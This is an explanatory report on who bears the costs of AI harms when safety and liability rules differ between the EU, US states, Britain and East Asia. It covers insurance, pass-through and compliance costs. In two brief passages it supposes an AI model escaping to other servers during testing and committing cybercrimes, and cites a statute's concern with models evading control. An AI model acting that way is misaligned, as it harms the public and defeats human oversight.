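# Who pays when AI safety rules differ between jurisdictions

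## Who can end up paying for harm from AI

Countries, US states and the European Union each set their own rules for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Some rules require a company to take precautions before it sells an AI product, and others settle who owes compensation after the product has hurt someone. The rules differ between jurisdictions in what they require, whom they cover, when they take effect, and how officials and courts enforce them. These differences are called regulatory divergence.

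Differences in AI safety rules can change how many accidents happen and who pays for them. Who pays can differ even between two jurisdictions where AI does about the same amount of damage. That damage is usually measured as expected harm, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts as $10,000. A company that a court orders to pay may not bear the full loss, because it can raise its prices or claim on its insurance. Economists therefore look for the cost incidence, meaning who ends up worse off once prices, compensation and insurance have adjusted.

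### Four groups

Developers are the companies that build AI models or systems. Users are the people and businesses that buy or use AI products. The public includes everyone harmed by those products who neither makes nor uses them, plus the taxpayers who fund relief when nobody else pays. Insurers charge a fee to cover the losses of these three groups. Deployers, the businesses that use a developer's system to serve others, don't fit neatly into one group. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model is a user when it buys and a seller when it serves its customers, so it may bear a cost itself or pass it on.

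Whether the victim is a user or a stranger matters a great deal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sorts AI accidents by this distinction and by size. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. A small accident to a user might be a minor injury after someone follows a model's faulty advice. In a large one, an AI coding agent that one firm bought from another might write a bug into a core technology platform and cause widespread shutdowns. For strangers, a small accident might be a model reproducing a rights-holder's copyrighted work. In a large one, a model might escape to other servers during testing and commit several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

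Users have some protection that strangers lack, since they can refuse to buy. In the economic survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell writes that the more risk consumers perceive in a product, the less they pay for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, similarly separates injuries to third parties from the losses of developers and deployers, and focuses on the injuries to third parties.

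### Four costs

Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, supplied the basic accounting in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi took it as axiomatic, as Posner recounts in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), that accident law exists mainly to reduce the sum of what accidents cost and what avoiding them costs. To these Calabresi added the expense of administering the system. For AI that gives three entries:

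- **Precaution:** what developers and others spend to prevent accidents, such as testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards.
- **Harm:** the injuries and losses that happen anyway.
- **Running claims and insurance:** lawyers, courts, claims handlers, and the insurer's own expenses and profit. This can be large. Shavell's 2005 survey cites estimates that the liability system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives.

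People can also lose out when a developer withholds a useful product from their jurisdiction, or when a price rise deters them from using it. They lose the benefits the product would have brought them. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody is billed for it. Shavell's model includes it, since the quantity to be maximised is the benefit people get from an activity minus the cost of care and the expected harm.

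Compensation moves harm from one party to another, so it is not a fifth cost. Calabresi counted a victim's failure to get compensation as a "secondary cost", and Posner objects that this mistakes a transfer for a cost, since money paid from an insurance pool to an injured person still exists afterwards. For Posner, the only real cost is what the insurer charges beyond the expected claims. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the victim could have bought insurance. A household that loses its savings in an AI-assisted fraud probably suffers more than ten thousand households combined would if each lost a ten-thousandth of the sum.

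Spreading a loss can do good even when it leaves the total unchanged. Fairness is a separate reason to ask who pays, though the two are easily confused. Geistfeld (2014), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, follows Calabresi in pointing out that "risk distribution" can refer to how resources are used, how widely losses are spread, or whether the result is just. Geistfeld imagines a community of 100 people choosing between two rules. The first makes everyone better off by 1 unit of welfare. The second makes 99 people better off by 1.10 units each and one person worse off by 8. The second rule produces the higher total, 100.9 against 100, so someone who cares only about totals has to choose it. Calabresi instead treated justice as a veto on what a society may do to cut costs.

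### Rules before harm, liability after it

Safety regulation applies before anyone gets hurt. An official body requires tests, safeguards or a licence, and can penalise a company that skips them even if no accident follows. Tran gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which classifies AI systems by perceived risk and sets obligations accordingly. Liability applies once someone has been harmed and claims compensation. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful, whereas under negligence it pays only if it was careless.

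The choice between strict liability and negligence shows how a rule can move a cost without changing the number of accidents. In the model that Shavell sets out, *x* is spending on care, *h* is the harm an accident does, and *p(x)* is the probability of an accident given that spending. The best level of care makes *x + p(x)h* as small as possible. A strictly liable developer pays both terms, so it chooses that level. Under negligence it chooses the same level, provided courts set the standard correctly, because a developer that has taken due care owes nothing. Some accidents happen all the same, equally often under either rule. With strict liability the developer pays for them, and with negligence the victims do. (This holds for a fixed amount of activity. A developer that never pays for those accidents will tend to sell too much.)

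Under safety regulation, developers pay for precautions in advance, and their customers cover part of the cost through higher prices. But a safety rule by itself does not compensate people hurt by the accidents that still happen. A jurisdiction with strict safety rules and weak liability can therefore be expensive for developers and still leave victims to bear their own losses.

When should a government use which? Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations, and AI comes out mixed on them:

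1. **Knowledge.** Liability does better where private parties understand the risk and its remedies better than officials do. A developer usually knows its own system best, although nobody may know very much about how a new model will behave.
2. **Ability to pay.** Liability does worse where the injurer could not pay in full, since a company has little reason to fear damages beyond what it owns. The largest AI accidents could be of this kind.
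3. **The chance of escaping suit.** Liability also does worse where injurers can expect that nobody will sue. Tran argues that opaque systems and long chains of firms make it hard for people hurt by AI to prove what went wrong and who caused it.
4. **Administrative cost.** Liability costs money to run only after harm has occurred, which is a real saving when accidents are rare. Regulators have to supervise the safe companies too.

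Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents should be handled mainly through liability, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. AI products pose both kinds of risk. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), supports using the two together because regulators know too little to set the right precautions, and liability is a weaker deterrent when injurers might escape suit or be unable to pay.

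### What an insurer does with the cost

Suppose 1,000 firms each face a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million in a year. An insurer that covers all of them can expect about ten losses, and if the losses are independent, the number will fall between about four and sixteen in nearly every year. Pooling makes the total predictable even though no firm can predict its own loss. Each firm pays a premium of $10,000, which is its expected loss, plus an amount for the insurer's expenses and margin. Liability insurance works this way for damages that policyholders owe to others. Trout cites some estimates that liability insurers make 90 per cent of all payments to victims under the law of civil wrongs. That money ultimately comes from policyholders and their customers, but insurers lose their own money when they have set premiums too low or when many claims arrive at once.

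### Two claims that sound alike

People who say that AI costs "the same" under two sets of rules may mean that expected harm is equal, with the same accidents happening to the same people, and only the payer differs. Or they may mean that the combined cost of precaution and harm is equal, but the mix differs. Suppose developers in one jurisdiction spend nothing on precaution and expected harm is $10 million a year, while developers in another spend $4 million a year and expected harm is $6 million. The total is $10 million in both places, but fewer people get hurt in the second.

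In Shavell's model, if two jurisdictions have the same total of precaution spending and expected harm but different mixes of the two, one has too little precaution and the other has too much. This is because each extra dollar of care prevents less harm than the dollar before it. If spending nothing and spending $4 million lead to the same total, some amount in between must lead to a lower one. Spending $2 million might bring expected harm down to $7 million, for a total of $9 million. The example below uses the simpler case, in which expected harm is equal and only the payer differs.

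### Two jurisdictions with the same expected harm

Suppose an AI product is sold in a lax jurisdiction and a strict one, and its expected harm is $10 million a year in each. Ordinary losses to users account for $6 million of this. The other $4 million comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that would cost bystanders $4 billion.

In the lax jurisdiction nobody is liable, so users bear their $6 million and the public bears its $4 million. In the strict jurisdiction the developer is liable for everything and buys insurance. The $12 million premium covers $10 million in expected claims and $2 million for the insurer's expenses and margin. The developer then raises its prices enough to recover 75 per cent of the premium. The share of a seller's extra cost that reaches buyers as a higher price is called the pass-through.

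| Who bears the cost ($ million a year, on average) | Lax jurisdiction | Strict jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Users, as uncompensated losses | 6 | 0 |
| Users, as higher prices | 0 | 9 |
| Developer | 0 | 3 |
| The public | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 12 |

The table has no row for the insurer because the $12 million it collects covers, on average, its claims, expenses and margin. The extra $2 million in the strict jurisdiction pays for the insurer's expenses and margin.

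Users in the strict jurisdiction are fully compensated but still $3 million a year worse off than users in the lax one. Of the $9 million they pay, $4.5 million goes towards their own losses, $3 million towards cover for bystanders and $1.5 million towards the insurer's expenses and margin. They pay less for their own losses than before, because the developer absorbs a quarter, but they are worse off overall because they now also pay to protect bystanders. That can be defended, since users benefit from the product and bystanders do not, but a consumer group that campaigned for strict liability to save its members money would not achieve that aim.

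In *Products Liability*, Geistfeld (1997) defines the full price of a product as *P = p + s + r(s)L*, where *p* is the cost of making it, *s* is spending on safety, *r(s)* is the risk of injury given that spending, and *L* is the loss. If nobody compensates buyers, they pay *p + s* for the product and bear *r(s)L* themselves. If the seller is liable, the purchase price includes *r(s)L* as well. For buyers who know the risk, the full price is the same either way. Users in the example would likewise bear $6 million in both jurisdictions if they were the only victims, insurance cost nothing to run and pass-through were complete.

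The 75 per cent pass-through is an assumption, and the result for users depends heavily on it. At 50 per cent, they would pay $6 million and break even. At 100 per cent, as Shavell's model of perfect competition implies, they would pay all $12 million. The actual rate depends on competition and on how readily buyers go elsewhere. A theoretical model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) suggests that a liable model provider might easily pass the cost to the firms that build on its model by raising access fees. The $2 million for the insurer may be too low. If each dollar of compensation cost another dollar to deliver, and the premium covered all of that cost, the premium would be $20 million and users would pay $15 million of it at 75 per cent pass-through.

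Averages also hide when losses occur. In 999 years out of 1,000, the rare event does not happen, the public in the lax jurisdiction pays nothing, and the strict jurisdiction just looks more expensive. In the remaining year, the lax jurisdiction's public loses $4 billion. The example assumes that someone in the strict jurisdiction can pay that claim and all others, but an insurer that set aside the $4 million it collects each year for the event would need 1,000 years to save $4 billion.

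### The argument in steps

The case for treating divergence as a question of who pays rests on four premises, and each could fail.

1. **Jurisdictions differ by enough to change somebody's costs**, either in the precautions they require or in whom they make liable. This would fail if developers built one product to the strictest standard and sold it everywhere on the same terms.
2. **Costs move after the law has assigned them.** Developers recover part of what they owe through prices, and insurers turn uncertain damages into premiums. Where a developer cannot raise its prices, or insurers will not sell it cover, more of the cost stays with it.
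3. **Changing the payer leaves expected harm about the same.** This is the premise most open to doubt, because a developer that pays for accidents has more reason to prevent them. The best-known argument on the other side is the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will settle on the same precautions whoever is liable.
4. **Victims can collect what the law says they are owed.** They cannot if no court reaches a foreign developer, or if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning that the damages exceed its assets and insurance.

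If all four hold, lax rules leave the cost of a given expected harm with users and the public, while strict rules shift it to developers and, through prices, largely back to users. Governments can then remove the differences between jurisdictions in who pays by aligning their rules. Aligning the rules would not provide the money for a loss bigger than developers and insurers can cover, or a way to price a loss with no credible upper limit. Under any of these schemes, the public bears whatever part of the loss developers and insurers cannot cover.

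## How AI safety rules differ between jurisdictions

Whether jurisdictions differ by enough to change somebody's costs is partly a matter of reading their laws. Counting the laws won't settle it. US states enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, by the tally that Babwah Brennen (2026) gives in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. But two states can pass laws with different titles that cost a developer the same, or copy each other's wording and still leave different people with the bill. It helps to split regulatory divergence into five dimensions:

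1. The standard: what a company has to do or avoid.
2. Who must meet it, which can depend on a company's revenue, the size of its model or what customers use the product for.
3. The date from which it applies.
4. Enforcement: who checks, and what a company loses if it fails.
5. Compensation: who owes money to a person the product has hurt.

The first four mostly determine who pays for precautions. The fifth determines who bears the harm that happens anyway, although a right to compensation is worth little where nobody enforces it.

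Laws often match in one respect and differ in another. New York and California require much the same safety documents from large developers, but New York requires them to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Britain and the EU both hold producers strictly liable for defective products, but only the EU has passed legislation extending that rule to software.

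### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is a safety regulation and gives victims no right to damages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, the highest of which covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

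The level below covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps steer a surgical robot. The developer of such a system (the "provider" in the Act) must manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that a person can oversee it, and assess it against the Act before selling it. Deployers have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions and put someone competent in charge of oversight, so the cost of precaution falls first on developers and then on deployers.

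These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in June postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation, Mondaq reports. The amendments also changed who must comply. An AI feature that only assists the user no longer counts as a "safety component" if its failure would endanger nobody, and some medium-sized companies now get concessions that only small ones had before. Until the duties apply, developers save the cost of compliance, and users and the public bear the harm from any accidents that compliance would have prevented, unless they can claim damages.

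General-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products, have been subject to separate duties since 2 August 2025. Developers must document each model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

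The American state laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models, set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties but not to any of those state laws.

### Who compensates victims in the EU

Damages come from a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), this covers cloud services and AI systems, and AI developers count as manufacturers.

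The Directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither directive, because the old one, from 1985, governs only products marketed before 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Products already on sale stay under the old directive, so both directives will apply for some years. AI products may switch sooner than most, because a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes.

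A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. With AI this is hard, since much of the evidence sits with the developer. The Directive eases the burden in stages:

1. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence.
2. The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose it. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
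3. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage, provided the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The second stage connects the Directive to the AI Act, because the Act's high-risk duties look like the mandatory safety rules that a claimant could cite. A person injured by a high-risk system in early 2027 probably can't cite them, since they won't yet apply. If so, the postponement lets developers spend less on precaution and makes them a little harder to sue.

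This strict liability is also narrower than in Shavell's model, where the injurer pays for every accident. If an AI system hurts somebody but was as safe as a person is entitled to expect, it isn't defective and the victim bears the loss. A developer also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. This development risk defence could matter a great deal for AI models whose behaviour surprises their developers. But developers lose a defence that makers of physical goods still have. They can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after sale if it came from software under their control, including an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update.

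The Directive protects some groups much better than others. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. They need not have bought the product, so a bystander has the same rights as a customer. But the Directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes or purely financial losses. A firm whose AI coding agent wrecks its servers has to rely on its contract or on national law, as does a household that loses its savings in an AI-assisted fraud.

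Among sellers, the manufacturer pays first. If a toy company puts its own name on a talking toy that runs on another company's model, the toy company is liable as the manufacturer, and the developer may also be liable if its model was the defective part. The victim can then recover the full amount from either. If the developer is outside the EU, an importer or authorised representative is also liable, so that the victim can sue somebody in Europe. If everyone liable is insolvent, a member state may run a compensation scheme, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

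For losses outside the Directive's scope, the Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made carelessness easier to prove in AI cases under national law. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). For example, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening tool now depends on national law, and bears the loss if that law requires proof the applicant can't get.

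The Product Liability Directive takes effect only through national legislation, which all 27 member states were supposed to have in place by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but on 4 December it had still not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

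When a member state is late to put a directive into national law, its residents normally can't enforce the directive against a company until the state does so. Under EU case law going back to the *Francovich* judgment of 1991, people who lose out because their government failed to implement a directive can sometimes claim damages from the government. Taxpayers would then pay for harm that developers were meant to cover under the Directive.

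### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, but three states have written similar laws for frontier models. For example, the final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a developer that has trained or begun training such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

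The law covers catastrophic risks, not ordinary accidents to users. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally.

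Each developer sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law holds it to them, so the state does not decide how safe a model must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe this approach, in which California lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise, while officials check their claims. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The weakness is that a developer that promises less has less to comply with. Two competitors in the same state could legally meet quite different standards, and comparing state statutes would not reveal the difference.

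In early December 2026, only California's law is in force. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules also start on 1 January 2027, but large developers there won't need a safety framework until 2028.

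Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, also from 2028, and developers pay for it. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial stake in each other, and bars developers from making the fee depend on the result. Even so, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. That seems right for the documents, since a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also satisfies California's law.

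Under all three laws, developers initially pay for precautions. New York also charges large developers, rather than taxpayers, for the cost of running its law, in proportional shares set by the state's financial services department. None of the laws creates a fund or a special claim for victims. Illinois can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). New York has the same maximums, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2026), and California's limit is $1 million per violation.

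The rare event in the earlier example would cost bystanders $4 billion. If it happened after a developer broke its own safety framework, a first penalty would be at most $1 million, one four-thousandth of the loss, and the state would collect it. The bystanders would have to sue for compensation under ordinary state tort law, where courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. If their suit failed, they would bear the loss themselves.

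### Colorado's repealed law

Colorado passed a broader law, its AI Act, in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, for example in hiring or lending. The state postponed its start date from February to June 2026, then repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Companies that had started preparing to comply had already borne part of the cost.

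The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

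Developers and deployers will still pay first for compliance, though presumably less. People harmed by an automated decision will know more about it, but the new law no longer requires companies to take care to protect them. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) credits federal pressure with narrowing state laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but notes that it did not stop the three frontier laws.

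### Britain and East Asia

Britain has no general AI safety statute. Parliament wrote its strict product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, with physical goods in mind, so a person hurt by stand-alone software generally has to prove carelessness or breach of contract. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its final report is due in late 2027, and the government will decide after that. For now, a British victim is more likely to bear the loss than a German victim will be once the new Directive applies in Germany. British developers selling into the EU will face the stricter rule on those sales.

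China regulates AI services mainly before and during their release. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, hold providers responsible for the content their services generate. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order providers to stop a service. Developers and the businesses that offer their models to the public therefore pay for precautions. Injured people can claim under the Civil Code, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products but does not specify whether an AI service counts as a product.

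South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's in outline, with duties for "high-impact" uses and for the largest models. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate and give advice, but contains no fines. Both countries' product liability statutes cover movable goods, which include a robot with faulty software but probably not a chatbot on a website. Users and the public in Japan therefore initially bear most losses from stand-alone AI and must prove fault to recover them.

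### The same text, enforced differently

Two countries with identical laws can still differ in who pays for damage done by AI, because their courts may apply the laws differently. Suppose both pass the same product liability act, and in each of them AI does €10 million a year of damage that the act covers. In one country, judges readily order developers to disclose evidence, and victims recover 80 per cent of their losses, so developers pay €8 million and victims bear €2 million. In the other, cases drag on, judges rarely accept that proof was excessively difficult, and victims recover 20 per cent, so developers pay €2 million and victims bear €8 million. The effect is the same as if the second country had limited damages to a fifth of the loss.

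The EU's Product Liability Directive forbids member states to adopt stricter or looser rules unless it expressly allows them to, but it leaves courts to decide which disclosure is "necessary and proportionate" and what counts as an excessive difficulty. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the disclosure rules go beyond what its courts could previously order, so Belgian judges will have to learn a new practice.

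The texts also differ slightly. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for helping claimants with proof, which the Directive may not permit. The Directive does permit countries to refuse developers the development risk defence. Finland will keep refusing it, while Germany allows it except for genetic engineering products. A Finnish victim of an undiscoverable defect could therefore collect compensation where a German victim would not.

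Uneven enforcement affects compensation because a victim in a lenient country recovers only what the courts there award, however safe the product is. It may well make no difference to precaution, since a sensible developer prepares for the toughest court and sells the same product everywhere.

Uneven enforcement is also hard to observe. If one country has few successful claims, its courts may be unhelpful to victims, or the products sold there may hurt fewer people. The Directive requires states to publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the Commission to collect them in a public database. The database will show how judges in different countries interpret the same text, but it won't include cases that settle or people who never sue.

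Fines can also differ in practice when the legal maximum is the same. New York and Illinois both set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. If New York caught half of all violations and Illinois one in ten, and both imposed the maximum, the expected penalty would be $500,000 in New York and $100,000 in Illinois. The Illinois audits might narrow such a gap. The EU has partly addressed this problem by putting the Commission's AI Office in charge of general-purpose models, so one body applies those rules for all 27 countries. National authorities will still supervise most high-risk systems, and they could differ in their budgets and in how strictly they enforce the rules.

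### The rules side by side

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. "Large frontier developers" are those that exceed 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties.

| Law | Standard | Who must meet it | Date | Enforcement | Who compensates victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for the largest models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Developers, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | AI Office; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Not covered |
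| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Developers, and deployers to a lesser extent | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities | Not covered |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The safety a person is entitled to expect | Manufacturers, including software developers; importers | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 | Individuals, through national courts | Developer or importer, without proof of fault |
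| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Left to state tort law |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but reports within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | State; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Left to state tort law |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Left to state tort law |
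| Colorado SB 26-189 | Disclosure and records for automated decisions | Developers and deployers | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Attorney general; up to $20,000 per violation | Left to other law |
| United Kingdom | No general AI statute | – | Software liability reform still a proposal | – | Whoever was careless or broke a contract; strict liability mainly for physical goods |
| China, Interim Measures | Content rules; security assessment and registration for some services | Providers of public AI services | August 2023 | Regulators, who can suspend a service | Civil Code; position of AI services unclear |
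| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Duties for high-impact uses and the largest models | Developers and deployers | 22 January 2026 | Ministry; up to 30 million won, after a grace period | Left to general law; strict liability for movable goods |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Cooperation with government policy | Businesses that develop or use AI | 2025 | Investigation and advice, no fines | Left to general law; strict liability for movable goods |

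## Compliance costs, prices and withheld products

Companies that complain about a patchwork of AI laws are usually objecting both to the cost of meeting strict rules and to the added cost of meeting rules that differ. Suppose one jurisdiction requires a safety test that costs $1 million. If a second jurisdiction requires the same test and accepts the same report, the developer still pays $1 million. If the second requires its own auditor and forms, the total might be $1.6 million, and only the extra $600,000 is a cost of divergence. Aligning the two rules would save that $600,000 and keep the test. Saving the full $1.6 million would mean repealing both rules and losing whatever safety the test provided.

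Tax registration gives some idea of how costs add up when companies must repeat a process in each country. The European Commission, in the impact assessment published with its AI Act proposal in April 2021, put the cost of registering for value added tax at €2,500 to €4,000 a year in one member state and €80,000 to €90,000 for the whole EU market. The Commission also warned that member states would probably pass their own AI laws if the EU did not, and that complying with several incompatible laws could cost at least as much as complying with the AI Act.

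AI rules differ in details that affect compliance costs. Fritz and Giardini, who run a database of digital laws called the Digital Policy Alert, went through 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coded 70 kinds of requirement. China and the EU both regulate discrimination by AI, for example, but China requires providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination, while the EU requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias. Paperwork written for one regulator probably won't satisfy the other. Incident reporting is a bigger problem, because each regime sets its own deadline, contents and recipients. A company then has to write several reports during an incident, when its staff should be fixing the problem, so these differences can reduce safety as well as raise costs.

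Finding out what the rules are can be expensive. According to *State AI Laws*, a guide for small businesses (Corbeels, 2026), the tracking firm MultiState counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 US states by March 2026. Most bills never become law, but somebody has to track them. The guide, last updated in July 2026, presents Colorado's repealed AI Act as current law with a June deadline. A small firm that trusted it might have paid to comply unnecessarily.

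### Fixed costs and small firms

Some compliance costs, such as the wages of people who handle complaints, grow with the number of users. Others are fixed, because a developer has to test and document a system once however many people use it. A fixed cost of $500,000 is 5 cents per user for a developer with 10 million users, and $50 per user for one with 10,000.

The Commission expected compliance for a typical high-risk system to cost its developer €6,000 to €7,000. €7,000 is about 4 per cent of a year's value added (sales minus what the firm buys from others) for the average small or medium-sized European firm, and about 0.01 per cent for the average large one. Most small firms could survive that cost, and the great majority wouldn't face it because they don't make high-risk AI.

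Quality management is a more serious expense. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, with documented procedures for designing, testing and changing their products. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, the background research for the Commission's assessment. They calculated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Even €193,000 is more than the average small or medium-sized firm's annual value added of €174,000. One expert they consulted gave a lower range of €80,000 to €160,000 for an organisation with 100 employees. A company with twenty high-risk products can spread most of the cost across them, and a manufacturer of medical devices will already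 have such a system. A start-up with one product has neither advantage, and Renda and colleagues accept that the expense may keep some newcomers out.

The Commission replied that much AI software is custom-made for one customer, so a large developer has to repeat much of the compliance work for each sale and gains less from its size than one might expect. It also argued that small firms benefit most from having one set of rules across the EU, because they rarely sell enough in any one country to recover the cost of adapting to its laws. The AI Act therefore makes small firms pay to comply with strict rules but saves them some of the cost of adapting to different national ones.

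Legislators can also exempt small firms from the heaviest duties, as the American frontier AI laws do. But an exemption gives firms near the threshold a reason to stay below it. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) suggests that some firms delay hiring because they would lose their concessions once they reached 250 employees.

### How much of the cost reaches the price

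Pass-through depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity that people buy or sell when the price changes by 1 per cent. Take a competitive market in which a new rule adds a cost *t* for each user, and the price rises by Δ*p* as a result. Buyers now pay Δ*p* more, so they buy less, in proportion to the demand elasticity *E*<sub>d</sub>. Sellers keep *t* − Δ*p* less on each sale, so they offer less, in proportion to the supply elasticity *E*<sub>s</sub>. The market settles where the two reductions match:

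*E*<sub>s</sub>(*t* − Δ*p*) = *E*<sub>d</sub>Δ*p*

Rearranging this gives the pass-through:

Δ*p* / *t* = *E*<sub>s</sub> / (*E*<sub>s</sub> + *E*<sub>d</sub>)

Both elasticities are expressed as positive numbers here. If supply elasticity is 3 and demand elasticity is 1, pass-through is 3/4, or 75 per cent, the figure used in the earlier two-jurisdiction example. A rule that costs 20 cents per user then raises the price by 15 cents. If the two elasticities are swapped, the price rises by only 5 cents, and sellers bear the other 15 cents because buyers can easily go elsewhere.

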